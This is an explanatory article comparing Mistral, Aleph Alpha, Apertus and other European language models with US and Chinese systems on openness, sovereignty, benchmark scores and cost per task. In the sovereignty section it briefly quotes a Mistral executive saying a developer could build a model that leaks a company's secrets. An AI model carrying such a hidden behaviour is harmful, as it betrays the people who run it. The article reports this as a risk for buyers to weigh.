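# Mistral and other European AI models compared with US and Chinese systems: reasons to choose or avoid them

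## European AI models and the choices open to European users

Mistral AI is a French company that makes large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is the best known of a small group of European developers. The strongest models come from US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while most of the leading models that anyone may download come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai. Europeans who choose a European model tend to cite the law that covers their data, support for the languages they work in, price, or the risk that a foreign supplier will cut them off. Those who choose other models mostly want a stronger one, and some doubt how independent a company can be if it trains on American chips.

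Europe here means the EU, the UK, Switzerland and Norway. EU law applies directly only in the EU; Norway adopts much of it by treaty, while the UK and Switzerland make their own laws. Where a model's origin is in doubt, it is classified by its owner's country, so Google's Gemini counts as a US model although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Weights, training and access

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities using a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters, and a model's "size" usually means how many it has. The developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text, comparing each prediction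 with the token that actually came next and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

Even a small model takes a lot of data and computing power to train. In 2026 OpenEuroLLM, a research consortium with EU funding, published a model with about 9 billion weights. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that training used roughly 10 trillion tokens of text and 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, in the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The result is a base model, which only predicts the next token. It cannot hold a conversation and does not refuse harmful requests, and the consortium warns against using it as a chatbot in its present state. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at tasks and strengthen the behavior that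 scored well.

Most people use AI models through an app. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers, usually for a charge per token. Both send the user's text to the operator. Users can also self-host, which means running the model on machines they control, whether owned or rented. This requires a copy of the model's weights, which only some developers release.

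The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code.

Open-weight models such as Mistral's disclose much less than fully open ones. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a register with Dutch academic funding, examined Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship of December 2025. It found the weights of both the base model and the finished assistant, but no training code, paper or datasheet (a description of the training data). Someone with a copy of Large 3 can run it, test it and train it further, but cannot look up what text it learned from or rebuild it. OpenEuroLLM released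 Prelude with its data, code, training logs and snapshots from during training, though the data for the last phase of training was still in preparation at launch.

Users can still do a lot with a model's weights alone. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for EU terminology and all 24 official EU languages. According to Slator, a news site for the language industry, the department built it by further training Mixtral, an older Mistral model, on multilingual data from the EU institutions. Outsiders can train a closed model this way only if its developer offers that as a service.

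### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. According to Nolan's 2026 Fortune article, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, later that year. It has released open models ever since, though they have generally trailed the top American systems (Nolan, 2026).

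Mistral 7B was named for its seven billion weights. The Mixtral models that followed were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights to process each token. This greatly reduces the computing needed per token, but the machine must still hold all the weights in memory. The general-purpose models since then have mostly been called Small, Medium or Large, and there are also specialist models for code, documents and speech.

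Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and gave its size as 675 billion weights, with 41 billion active at a time (Mistral, 2025). It also released three small models, of 3, 8 and 14 billion weights, for PCs and other local devices. In March 2026 it released Small 4, which it presented as one model that took over the work of three specialist lines, for reasoning, images and code (Mistral, 2026). The German technology news site heise online reported in *Mistral AI* that Medium 3.5, released in April, had 128 billion weights and could run on four GPUs.

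Mistral's current flagship, Large 4 (nicknamed "Le Chonk"), has a trillion weights. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that 49 billion of them are active, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion. Franzen also reports that Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, using text in more than 160 languages. According to Mistral's own figures, the model matches the best Chinese open models at coding but is behind the leading closed US ones.

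Mistral released a preview of the model through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Between those dates, the company's most capable model was, for practical purposes, closed. Mistral's models are usually open-weight, but a buyer has to check whether the weights of a particular model are available at the time.

Mistral also drops models from its API fairly quickly. Its catalogue, *Models Overview*, now lists Large 3 among its deprecated and retired models, along with Medium 3.5, well within a year of its launch. Deprecation is notice that a model will be withdrawn. API customers then have to move to a newer model and test everything again, while customers who downloaded the weights can keep using the old one.

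Mistral launched its chat product as Le Chat on 26 February 2024 and renamed it Vibe in May 2026, when it joined the chatbot to its programming tools. Mistral's *Le Chat* (2024) now carries a notice of the change. Accounts and old conversations moved across, according to Mistral's *Le Chat is now Vibe*. Since 22 September, Vibe has had two parts: Work, which includes ordinary chat, and Code. Surveys and news reports from before the summer of 2026 use the old name.

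Mistral has raised money quickly by European standards. In September 2025 it raised about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, according to Kaufmann's *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (DW, 2026). A year later it raised €3 billion more in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* puts the company's valuation at more than €21 billion, including the new money, and describes the round as the largest share sale ever completed by a European technology company. Mistral is also borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris.

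### Other European developers

Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, was for some time Germany's counterpart to Mistral. It makes fairly small language models for companies and government agencies, and released its newest, Kolibri, with open weights on 3 October 2026. According to Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026), the model works in German and English and uses about 3.5 billion of its 78 billion weights for each token, and Aleph Alpha trained it from scratch in Germany and Finland. LeMagIT, a French trade publication, judged in *Kolibri : Aleph Alpha lance un LLM dédié aux organisations allemandes* (2026) that Kolibri is not the best-performing open-weight reasoning model, and that the reasons to choose it are its command of German, its fit with European law and its efficiency.

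Aleph Alpha may not stay a purely European company for long. On 16 September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer. If regulators approve, the two will trade as Cohere, with headquarters in Berlin and Toronto and a research centre in Heidelberg. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the combined firm's reported value as $20 billion and notes that the German retailer Schwarz Group planned to put in €500 million. The firm advertises itself as a "transatlantic" sovereign supplier, which suits customers worried about the US or Chinese government, but those who want a supplier under European control alone will have to look at who ends up owning it.

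Apertus is Switzerland's public model, built by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It is fully open and comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion weights. The first version came out in September 2025, and version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, added images, sound and better reasoning (CSCS, 2026). Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said there that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", and that its purpose is to give organisations something transparent to build on.

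EuroLLM is a university project with a similar outlook and a stronger focus on languages. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes a model with 22 billion weights that covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Researchers at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon lead the work, with partners in France and Britain. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* attributes the project to concern about relying on OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose models offer limited openness and may not always be available.

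OpenEuroLLM is larger and more official. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates its 20 partners, and its co-leader is AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the US chipmaker AMD. In March 2026 OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported that it had been allocated substantial time on four European supercomputers and would need still more for its final models. Its first release, Prelude, shows how much European work builds on work from elsewhere. Prelude closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a model from China's Alibaba. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of its training mix, and other languages make up the rest.

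Other German AI companies are often mentioned with these, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Neura Robotics, but they do not offer a general-purpose language model that competes with GPT or Claude. The European commercial options for everyday text and code are therefore Mistral and, for German, Aleph Alpha.

### Four questions of sovereignty

AI sovereignty is the ability of a user or a country to keep using, inspecting, changing and governing its AI without a foreign party's consent. Vendors use the term more loosely in sales material. Mistral divides it into control over data, models, computing and the finished systems. None of these depends on the supplier's nationality, so a bank that ran a Chinese open-weight model in its own data centre could satisfy all four. In the interview with Kaufmann, Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital-industry association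 Bitkom, defined sovereignty for countries as having substantial capabilities in key technologies and the freedom to decide from which countries to buy the rest. By that definition, importing a US model does not undermine sovereignty as long as the buyer could choose otherwise.

Four questions make the offers easier to compare. **Who trained the model?** The trainer's choices about data, languages and refusals are built into the weights, so they remain whichever server runs the model. **Who runs it?** The operator receives the user's text and decides which version of the model responds. **Whose law applies to the operator?** A state's legal authority over a company, or jurisdiction, still applies when the company's servers are in another country. A promise of "data residency", meaning storage and processing in a given territory, therefore does not settle this question. **Who can withdraw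 the model?** A government can force a company to suspend a model, as a US export-control directive did in June 2026, when Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks and customers abroad had no say.

The table lists answers to the four questions for the main routes open to a European user. European regulators can also bar a service from their own markets, but the last column leaves this out because it applies to every route.

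| Route | Who trained it | Who runs it | Whose law applies to the operator | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model from a US company | A US company | The same company | US law, and EU law for its business in the EU | The company, or the US government by order |
| US model from an EU data centre | A US company | The developer or a cloud company, usually also from the US | US law through the parent company, and EU law | The developer, the cloud company or the US government |
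| Chinese company's own app or API | A Chinese company | The same company | Chinese law, and EU law for its business in the EU | The company or the Chinese government |
| Chinese open weights on European servers | A Chinese company | The user or a European host | Law of the user's or host's country | A host can end its service; nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
| Mistral's API | Mistral | Mistral | French and EU law | Mistral |
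| Mistral weights, self-hosted | Mistral | The user | Law of the user's country | Nobody, if the user keeps to the licence |
| Fully open European research model | Universities and public research centres | The user or a host | Law of the user's or host's country | A host can end its service; nobody can recall a downloaded copy |

A model's brand does not reliably show which company supplies or operates it. On the day Mistral released Large 3, it also offered the model through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, where customers use a French model run by an American company. Mistral's own catalogue includes GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a company can use a Chinese model while dealing only with a supplier in Paris.

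How reassuring the second arrangement is depends on how much the first question matters to the user. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that a developer could adjust a model's behaviour so that it leaks a company's secrets. Running the model on a European server does not remove such a fault from the weights, though cutting the model off from the internet makes the fault much harder to exploit. Stock was promoting a rival product and did not cite a case of this happening.

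Stock also argued that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". This is true of copies people already have, whether the weights are Chinese or French, but it doesn't guarantee access to future models. A developer can stop publishing weights, or a government can stop it from doing so, which is why Stock raised the prospect of Chinese export controls. Users would then keep a working model that slowly falls behind newer ones.

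Full openness partly addresses this, because another group could continue the work from the data and code, given enough computing power. It also suits users who need to know exactly what they run. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents in-house. A local company, Artificialy, adapted the smaller version for this work, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Users without suitable machines can go through a host such as Public AI, which offers the 70-billion-parameter version through a chatbot and a service for developers (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). They then depend on the host to keep the service running, though they can take the same weights to another one.

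## Benchmark tests of general and coding ability

Mistral's best model is far behind the leading closed US models on nearly every published test. It also trails the strongest Chinese open-weight models in general ability, though it is about level with most of them in coding. The size of these gaps depends on the tests and rivals chosen. In October 2026, a leading ranking replaced many of its tests three weeks after Mistral Large 4 first appeared, and the model's score dropped by a third although the model had not changed.

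### How a composite index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking. One benchmark usually covers a single skill, so testing firms combine several into an index. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and the companies that host them. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 as a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each counting for a quarter.

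| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Secret tasks or answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 office tasks that belong to long projects | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 business workflows across different software | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks that draw on long PDF documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 jobs at a computer's command line | 10% | No |
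| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 scientific research jobs at the command line | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

To get a model's total, the firm multiplies its score on each test by the test's weight and adds up the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61% of the CritPt problems, which adds 6.1 points to the model's total of 58. A quarter of the total comes from scientific research tasks that few offices would give to a model, so it does not measure the share of ordinary work that a model gets right.

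Many models also let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering, and rankings usually show results at the highest setting. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort. A company that lowers the setting to save money therefore gets much weaker performance than it would at the ranked setting.

Artificial Analysis changes its tests when the best models have nearly mastered them, so scores are comparable only within one version. Version 4 came out in January 2026. On 4 September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that no longer separated the top models, and gave more weight to secret tests "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 followed within weeks and introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and, as the firm announced on X, a workflow test with secret tasks. Version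 5, released on 27 October, was the largest change since January.

### From 38 points to 25

The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3. This made it the strongest model from outside the US and China, but it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026). The preview scored 25 on version 5. The finished model scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions.

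According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, a range that includes Large 4's 13-point loss. AI agents write the site's articles and based this one on a report in the French trade publication ActuIA, so the range is second-hand.

The usual explanation is contamination. Questions from public tests circulate online, often with their answers, and some end up in training data, so a model can score well because it has already seen them. Developers can also overfit to a public test without any copying, by trying several ways of training and keeping whichever scores best on it. The resulting model is better at the test than at similar work. Secret tests prevent most of this, and version 5 was the first to put most of its weight (60%) on secret tasks or answers. If the makers of open-weight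 models had relied on public tests more than the US companies had, the change would lower their scores more.

The results of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fit this explanation well. It had the highest score of any model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that it scored 25.5% on the secret FrontierCode 2.0. Opus 5.5 scored 46% on that test. However, the tests also differ in that Terminal-Bench sets command-line tasks, while FrontierCode grades changes to existing software by its maintainers' standards.

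Other results suggest that contamination is only part of the explanation. The gap between open-weight and closed models is widest on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 scored 59% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best models with downloadable weights, scored 13%. That test makes up 15% of the index and accounts for about 7 of the 26 points between the two models. FrontierCode, whose tasks are secret, has the same weight, but its gap (46% against 28%) accounts for fewer than 3 points.

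Artificial Analysis also revised its AA-Omniscience benchmark in a way that comes close to a direct check for memorisation. It removed the questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some faulty ones and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, and the median change was 0.6. Scores would probably have fallen further if models had memorised many of the published questions.

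Contamination and harder scientific tasks probably both contributed to the fall in scores, and the breakdown by test suggests that the harder tasks were the larger cause. To the extent that contamination caused the fall, the old scores overstated how good open-weight models were at every kind of work. To the extent that harder tasks caused it, the old scores were a fair guide to easier work, and the new ones are mainly a warning to buyers who want a model for research.

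Le Fil IA points out that secret tests also have a drawback, because outsiders can no longer check the questions and have to trust the firm that sets them. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, argued the day after the launch that developers know fairly well how to raise a benchmark score, but that designing a benchmark worth scoring well on is much harder (Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*).

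### How far open models are behind closed ones

When Artificial Analysis announced version 5, it put the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models at 12 points, up from 3 on version 4.3. Both figures count Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could download that day were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Both scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5. The same gap was 12 points on version 4.3. Large 4's gap to Opus 5.5 grew from 20 points on the old version to 32 on the new one.

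| Intelligence Index | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | 58 |
| Gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights promised) | 3 | 12 |
| Gap to the best downloadable model | 12 | 26 |
| Gap to Mistral Large 4 | 20 (preview) | 32 (released model) |

Moonshot had said that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, according to 杨. Publication would narrow the gap for downloadable models from 26 points to 12 without any model getting better. Someone who has to install a model this week should consider only weights that are already public. Someone planning a purchase months ahead can reasonably count weights promised by a specific date, while allowing for the chance that the company changes its mind.

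On version 5 of the index, Large 4 is one point ahead of Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. The preview had tied with Meta's model at 25 points. Mistral wrote in its launch post of 6 October that Large 4 was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe", a claim that the coding results support much better. In the chart that Mistral published with the weights, Large 4 solved 41% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Muse Spark Open solved 6%.

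The leading closed models also change. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the top score, 60, while the US export-control directive was keeping it off the market. The best available model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. The best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, had 44, which put them 16 points behind Fable 5 and 12 behind Opus 4.8. A month later, with Fable 5 back on sale, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within three points of it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, Opus 5.5 led on version 5 for a single day before Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

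Other measures lead to different conclusions. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top US and Chinese models had almost closed in 2025, but warned that benchmarks were not keeping up with the models and that their reliability was increasingly in doubt. The version 5 results come from a later generation of models and much harder tasks, so they do not refute that finding, but they make it a poor guide for a purchase at the end of 2026.

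The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives a margin of error for each model. The leading model usually changes within months. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

The website LMArena ranks models by user votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. When Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, it ranked second among open models that do not reason step by step before answering, according to the news site The Decoder. DeepSeek had released a stronger version of its own model the day before. LMArena votes are good evidence of what people like in a short exchange, including tone and layout, but weak evidence of whether a model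 can finish a long piece of work.

### Coding

Mistral advertises Large 4 mainly as a model for programmers, and the case for it is strongest in coding. The figures come from sources with different interests, so the table lists who published each one.

| Test | Published by | Mistral Large 4 | Chinese open-weight models | US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Mistral, 29 October | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3%, GLM-5.3 17.8%, Kimi K3 17.3% | Not in Mistral's chart |
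| FrontierCode 2.0, separate runs | Artificial Analysis, 27 October | Below 28% (preview) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28% | Claude Opus 5.5 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mistral, 29 October | 41% | GLM-5.3 40%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 31%, Kimi K3 21% | Claude Mythos 5.1 60.9%, from Nolan |
| Coding Agent Index | Mistral, 29 October, from Artificial Analysis | 48% | GLM-5.3 about the same | Not in Mistral's comparison |
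| Blind comparisons by Surge | Mistral, 29 October | Share of wins given in the next columns | 64% against GLM-5.3, 64% against Kimi K3, 56% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22% against Claude Opus 5.5 |

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes a coding agent. The model receives a real open-source project and a change to make, and markers judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the result. Code that runs can still fail, for instance because it changes more than it should, doesn't follow the project's style or risks breaking something else. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero.

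Mistral's chart puts Large 4 first among open-weight models on FrontierCode, 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or about half a task out of 132. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, three times per task, and got 28% for the 17 October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort, nine points higher than in Mistral's chart. That was the best result for any open-weight model, and it also beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which got 25.7%. The two DeepSeek scores probably differ because of the model version, the effort setting and the harness, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and see the results. The difference is much larger than Large 4's lead, so the safest conclusion is that Large 4 is among the better open models on FrontierCode, and perhaps behind DeepSeek.

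Large 4 is far behind the closed leaders on this test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, about two and a half times Large 4's score. This figure also comes from the seller, but Artificial Analysis's 46% for the older Opus 5.5 makes it believable.

Mistral reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% for the preview to 41% for the finished model, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 scored 40%. The test has 66 tasks, and if each model tries every task three times, as Artificial Analysis does for its main index, a one-point lead is about two successful attempts out of 198. The gain over the preview is far too large to dismiss as a difference of a few attempts, though Mistral's chart labels the preview's score as self-reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 67% was already public when Mistral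 claimed the lead among open-weight models, so the claim depended on Moonshot not having released the weights.

Large 4's Terminal-Bench score rose 13 points between the preview and the release, but its Intelligence Index score rose just one point. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10% in the index, so a 13-point gain there adds only 1.3 points. If the two Terminal-Bench figures carry over to the index, the model's other scores barely moved, taken together. Three weeks of extra training seem to have made it much better at command-line work and hardly better at anything else in the index.

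The Coding Agent Index, also from Artificial Analysis, tests models as coding agents. In October it was the average of three benchmarks. The preview scored 61.7% on DeepSWE (software engineering tasks), 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a body of code) and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. These scores average 49.8%, the figure Mistral gave on 6 October. Mistral gave 48% for the finished model.

A rise from 28% to 41% on one of the three scores should have lifted the average by about four points. For the average to fall, the other two scores must have dropped from about 61% to about 52%, unless the measurements differ. They probably do, because the preview's numbers came from private runs that Artificial Analysis made before it launched the new version of the index, and the later number came from the public version. Either way, the two totals are not enough to establish whether Large 4 improved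 overall as a coding agent. They do support Mistral's claim that Large 4 and GLM-5.3 are "effectively tied". Mistral adds that Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task, which is relevant to price.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human judgements to AI developers, carried out the blind comparisons for Mistral. For the preview, professional annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.22, Large 4 averaged 3.74, GLM-5.3 averaged 3.60 and Kimi K3 averaged 3.59. For the finished model, Surge's graders chose between two answers shown side by side. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, and to Opus 5.5 in 22%.

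Human graders can notice things that automatic checks miss, such as code that is hard to read, and hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting their choices. But Mistral commissioned the comparison and decided which results to publish. Andreas Maier, a German computer scientist, sorted the launch claims by source and concluded that the independent results were more modest than the company's own. Large 4 came tenth of 23 models in Artificial Analysis's comparison (Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*). According to Maier, Mistral's own model card ranks Large 4 behind the leading Chinese open models, which the launch posts don't state as plainly. The Surge results agree with the independent ones on the main point, since graders chose the closed US model nearly four times out of five.

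### Smaller models for specific jobs

Sellers of open-weight models often reply that most business tasks are much easier than these tests. A company that wants to sort customer emails or copy figures from invoices needs a model that does one job reliably. It can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the job done well. The fine-tuned model can be small enough to run on the company's own machines, but it can get worse at other tasks.

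The argument is sound in principle, and real cases support it, including the European Commission's translation model built on Mixtral and Ticino's adapted version of Apertus. These cases show that public bodies find adapted models useful. Showing that they are good enough to replace a leading closed model would require running both on the same documents and comparing the errors and the cost of correcting them.

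Most of the measured evidence that small models can do well is about general ability. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. The model had not been fine-tuned for a particular customer. The software developer Simon Willison noted that its score matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind those of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison (2026)). The index moved to harder tasks and more secret ones in September and October, so the small model may no longer score so close to the large ones.

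Mistral's smaller models do badly on the new version. Medium 3.5 scores 5 points and Small 4 scores 4, against 26 for Large 4. Scores this low are weak evidence of how a model handles simple work, but they do mean that a customer cannot count on the smaller models for anything complicated. Customers would need tests on their own tasks to justify using them.

Fine-tuning also works on Chinese and American open weights, so it is a reason to prefer an open-weight model to a closed one, but only a weak reason to prefer Mistral to Alibaba or DeepSeek. Mistral's advantage would have to come from the help it gives customers with fine-tuning. It sells a service, Forge, that gives customers the training tools it used for Large 4, so it profits from the argument that tailored models are enough.

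### What the tests leave out

The Intelligence Index consists mainly of text tasks in English, and Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately. A Portuguese insurer or a Finnish ministry learns little from it about how well a model handles letters in its own language. The index also does not measure how well a model works with a particular company's software, or how often it fails when given the same request a thousand times. Refusals can distort comparisons too, because a model that declines a legitimate security task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it.

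A buyer can cover some of this with a small trial in which staff run real tasks through two or three models and grade the results without seeing the models' names. The main risk is reading too much into a small difference. With 100 tasks and models that succeed about half the time, a difference of up to roughly 14 points can easily be chance, although giving all the models the same tasks helps. A trial of that size would probably reveal a gap as wide as the one between Large 4 and Opus 5.5 on difficult coding, but it could not settle whether Large 4 or GLM-5.3 is better at coding, which the published benchmarks have not settled either.

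## Measurements of price, hardware needs and emissions

Mistral charges less per token for Large 4 than Z.ai does for GLM-5.3. Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a job, though, because models need very different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates. Large 4 also has a lower measured running cost than GLM-5.3, but some Chinese models cost even less to run and score about as well or better.

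### From price per token to cost per finished task

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output includes the model's reasoning, even where the user never sees it. The expected cost of a finished task is:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate

The success rate is the share of attempts that produce a usable result. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each finished task costs twice as much as a single attempt.

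Mistral's list prices for Large 4 in early December 2026 were $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. GLM-5.3's were $1.40 and $4.40, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*. Claude Sonnet 5, a closed US model that ranks below Anthropic's Opus models, had list prices of $2 and $10 in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*.

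Suppose Large 4 reads a million tokens and writes 13,000 in one attempt at a coding task. Artificial Analysis measured about this ratio for GLM-5.3, which wrote 1.3 tokens for every 100 it read. Mistral says Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3, so the example gives GLM-5.3 about 1.9 times as many. Both models score about 48% on the Coding Agent Index, and the example uses that as the success rate for all three models.

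| Model | Assumed input tokens | Assumed output tokens | Cost per attempt | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000,000 | 13,000 | $0.73 | $1.52 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,887,000 | 24,500 | $2.75 | $5.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,000,000 | 13,000 | $2.13 | $4.44 |

GLM-5.3 costs twice as much per token as Mistral Large 4 but nearly four times as much per finished task. The assumptions behind this comparison favor Sonnet 5, which solved only 5% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September, compared with 42% for GLM-5.3. Even if Sonnet 5 never failed, it would have to use about 30% fewer tokens than Large 4 to match its cost per finished task.

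These estimates are higher than what most real coding agents cost, because the formula leaves out caching. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of the input is text that the operator has already processed. Operators store the results of that processing and charge much less for the repeated input: $0.07 per million tokens for Large 4, $0.26 for GLM-5.3 and $0.20 for Sonnet 5. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, an attempt costs 16 cents with Large 4 and 81 cents with GLM-5.3.

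The price of cached input can matter more than any other price. In September, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote more output tokens per task than GLM-5.3 (89,000 against 71,000) but cost $0.27 per task against $2.01, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とGLM-5.3 (Max)*. DeepSeek's input and output prices were about a quarter of Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3, but its cached price of $0.006 was less than a fortieth of Z.ai's.

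Headlines tend to compare output prices. The French news site Actu Alt Plus, in *Mistral Large 4* (2026), reported that Claude Opus 5.5's output price was 4.8 times Large 4's. In the example above, output makes up only 4% of the cost of a Large 4 attempt, or 17% with caching. Opus 5.5 also succeeds more often, scoring 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, about 2.3 times Large 4's 19.7%, although the two scores come from separate runs. If all prices differed by a factor of 4.8, Opus 5.5 would have to use fewer than half as many tokens per attempt as Large 4 to be cheaper per accepted change at these success rates.

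Staff time can easily reverse this result. If an engineer who costs the employer €60 an hour takes ten minutes to check each attempt, then at those success rates an accepted change needs about five checks with Large 4, or €51 of staff time, and just over two with Opus 5.5, or €22. This difference is much larger than the saving on tokens. The formula also applies only if repeated attempts eventually succeed, but a model cannot do some tasks at all. The cheaper model is therefore the better buy when it rarely fails or when software can check the result automatically.

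### Measured cost per task

Artificial Analysis publishes the measured cost per task of running each model on its Intelligence Index. According to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, it adds up the charges for every type of token, divides by the number of tasks in each test and weights the tests as in the index. Failed tasks count too, so a model that stops early looks cheap. The table gives the figures for early December 2026, on version 5 of the index.

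| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | $5.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28 | $0.58 |
| Mistral Large 4, high reasoning | 26 | $2.06 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 25 | $4.21 |
| Mistral Large 4, medium reasoning | 23 | $1.41 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.04 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 | $0.04 |

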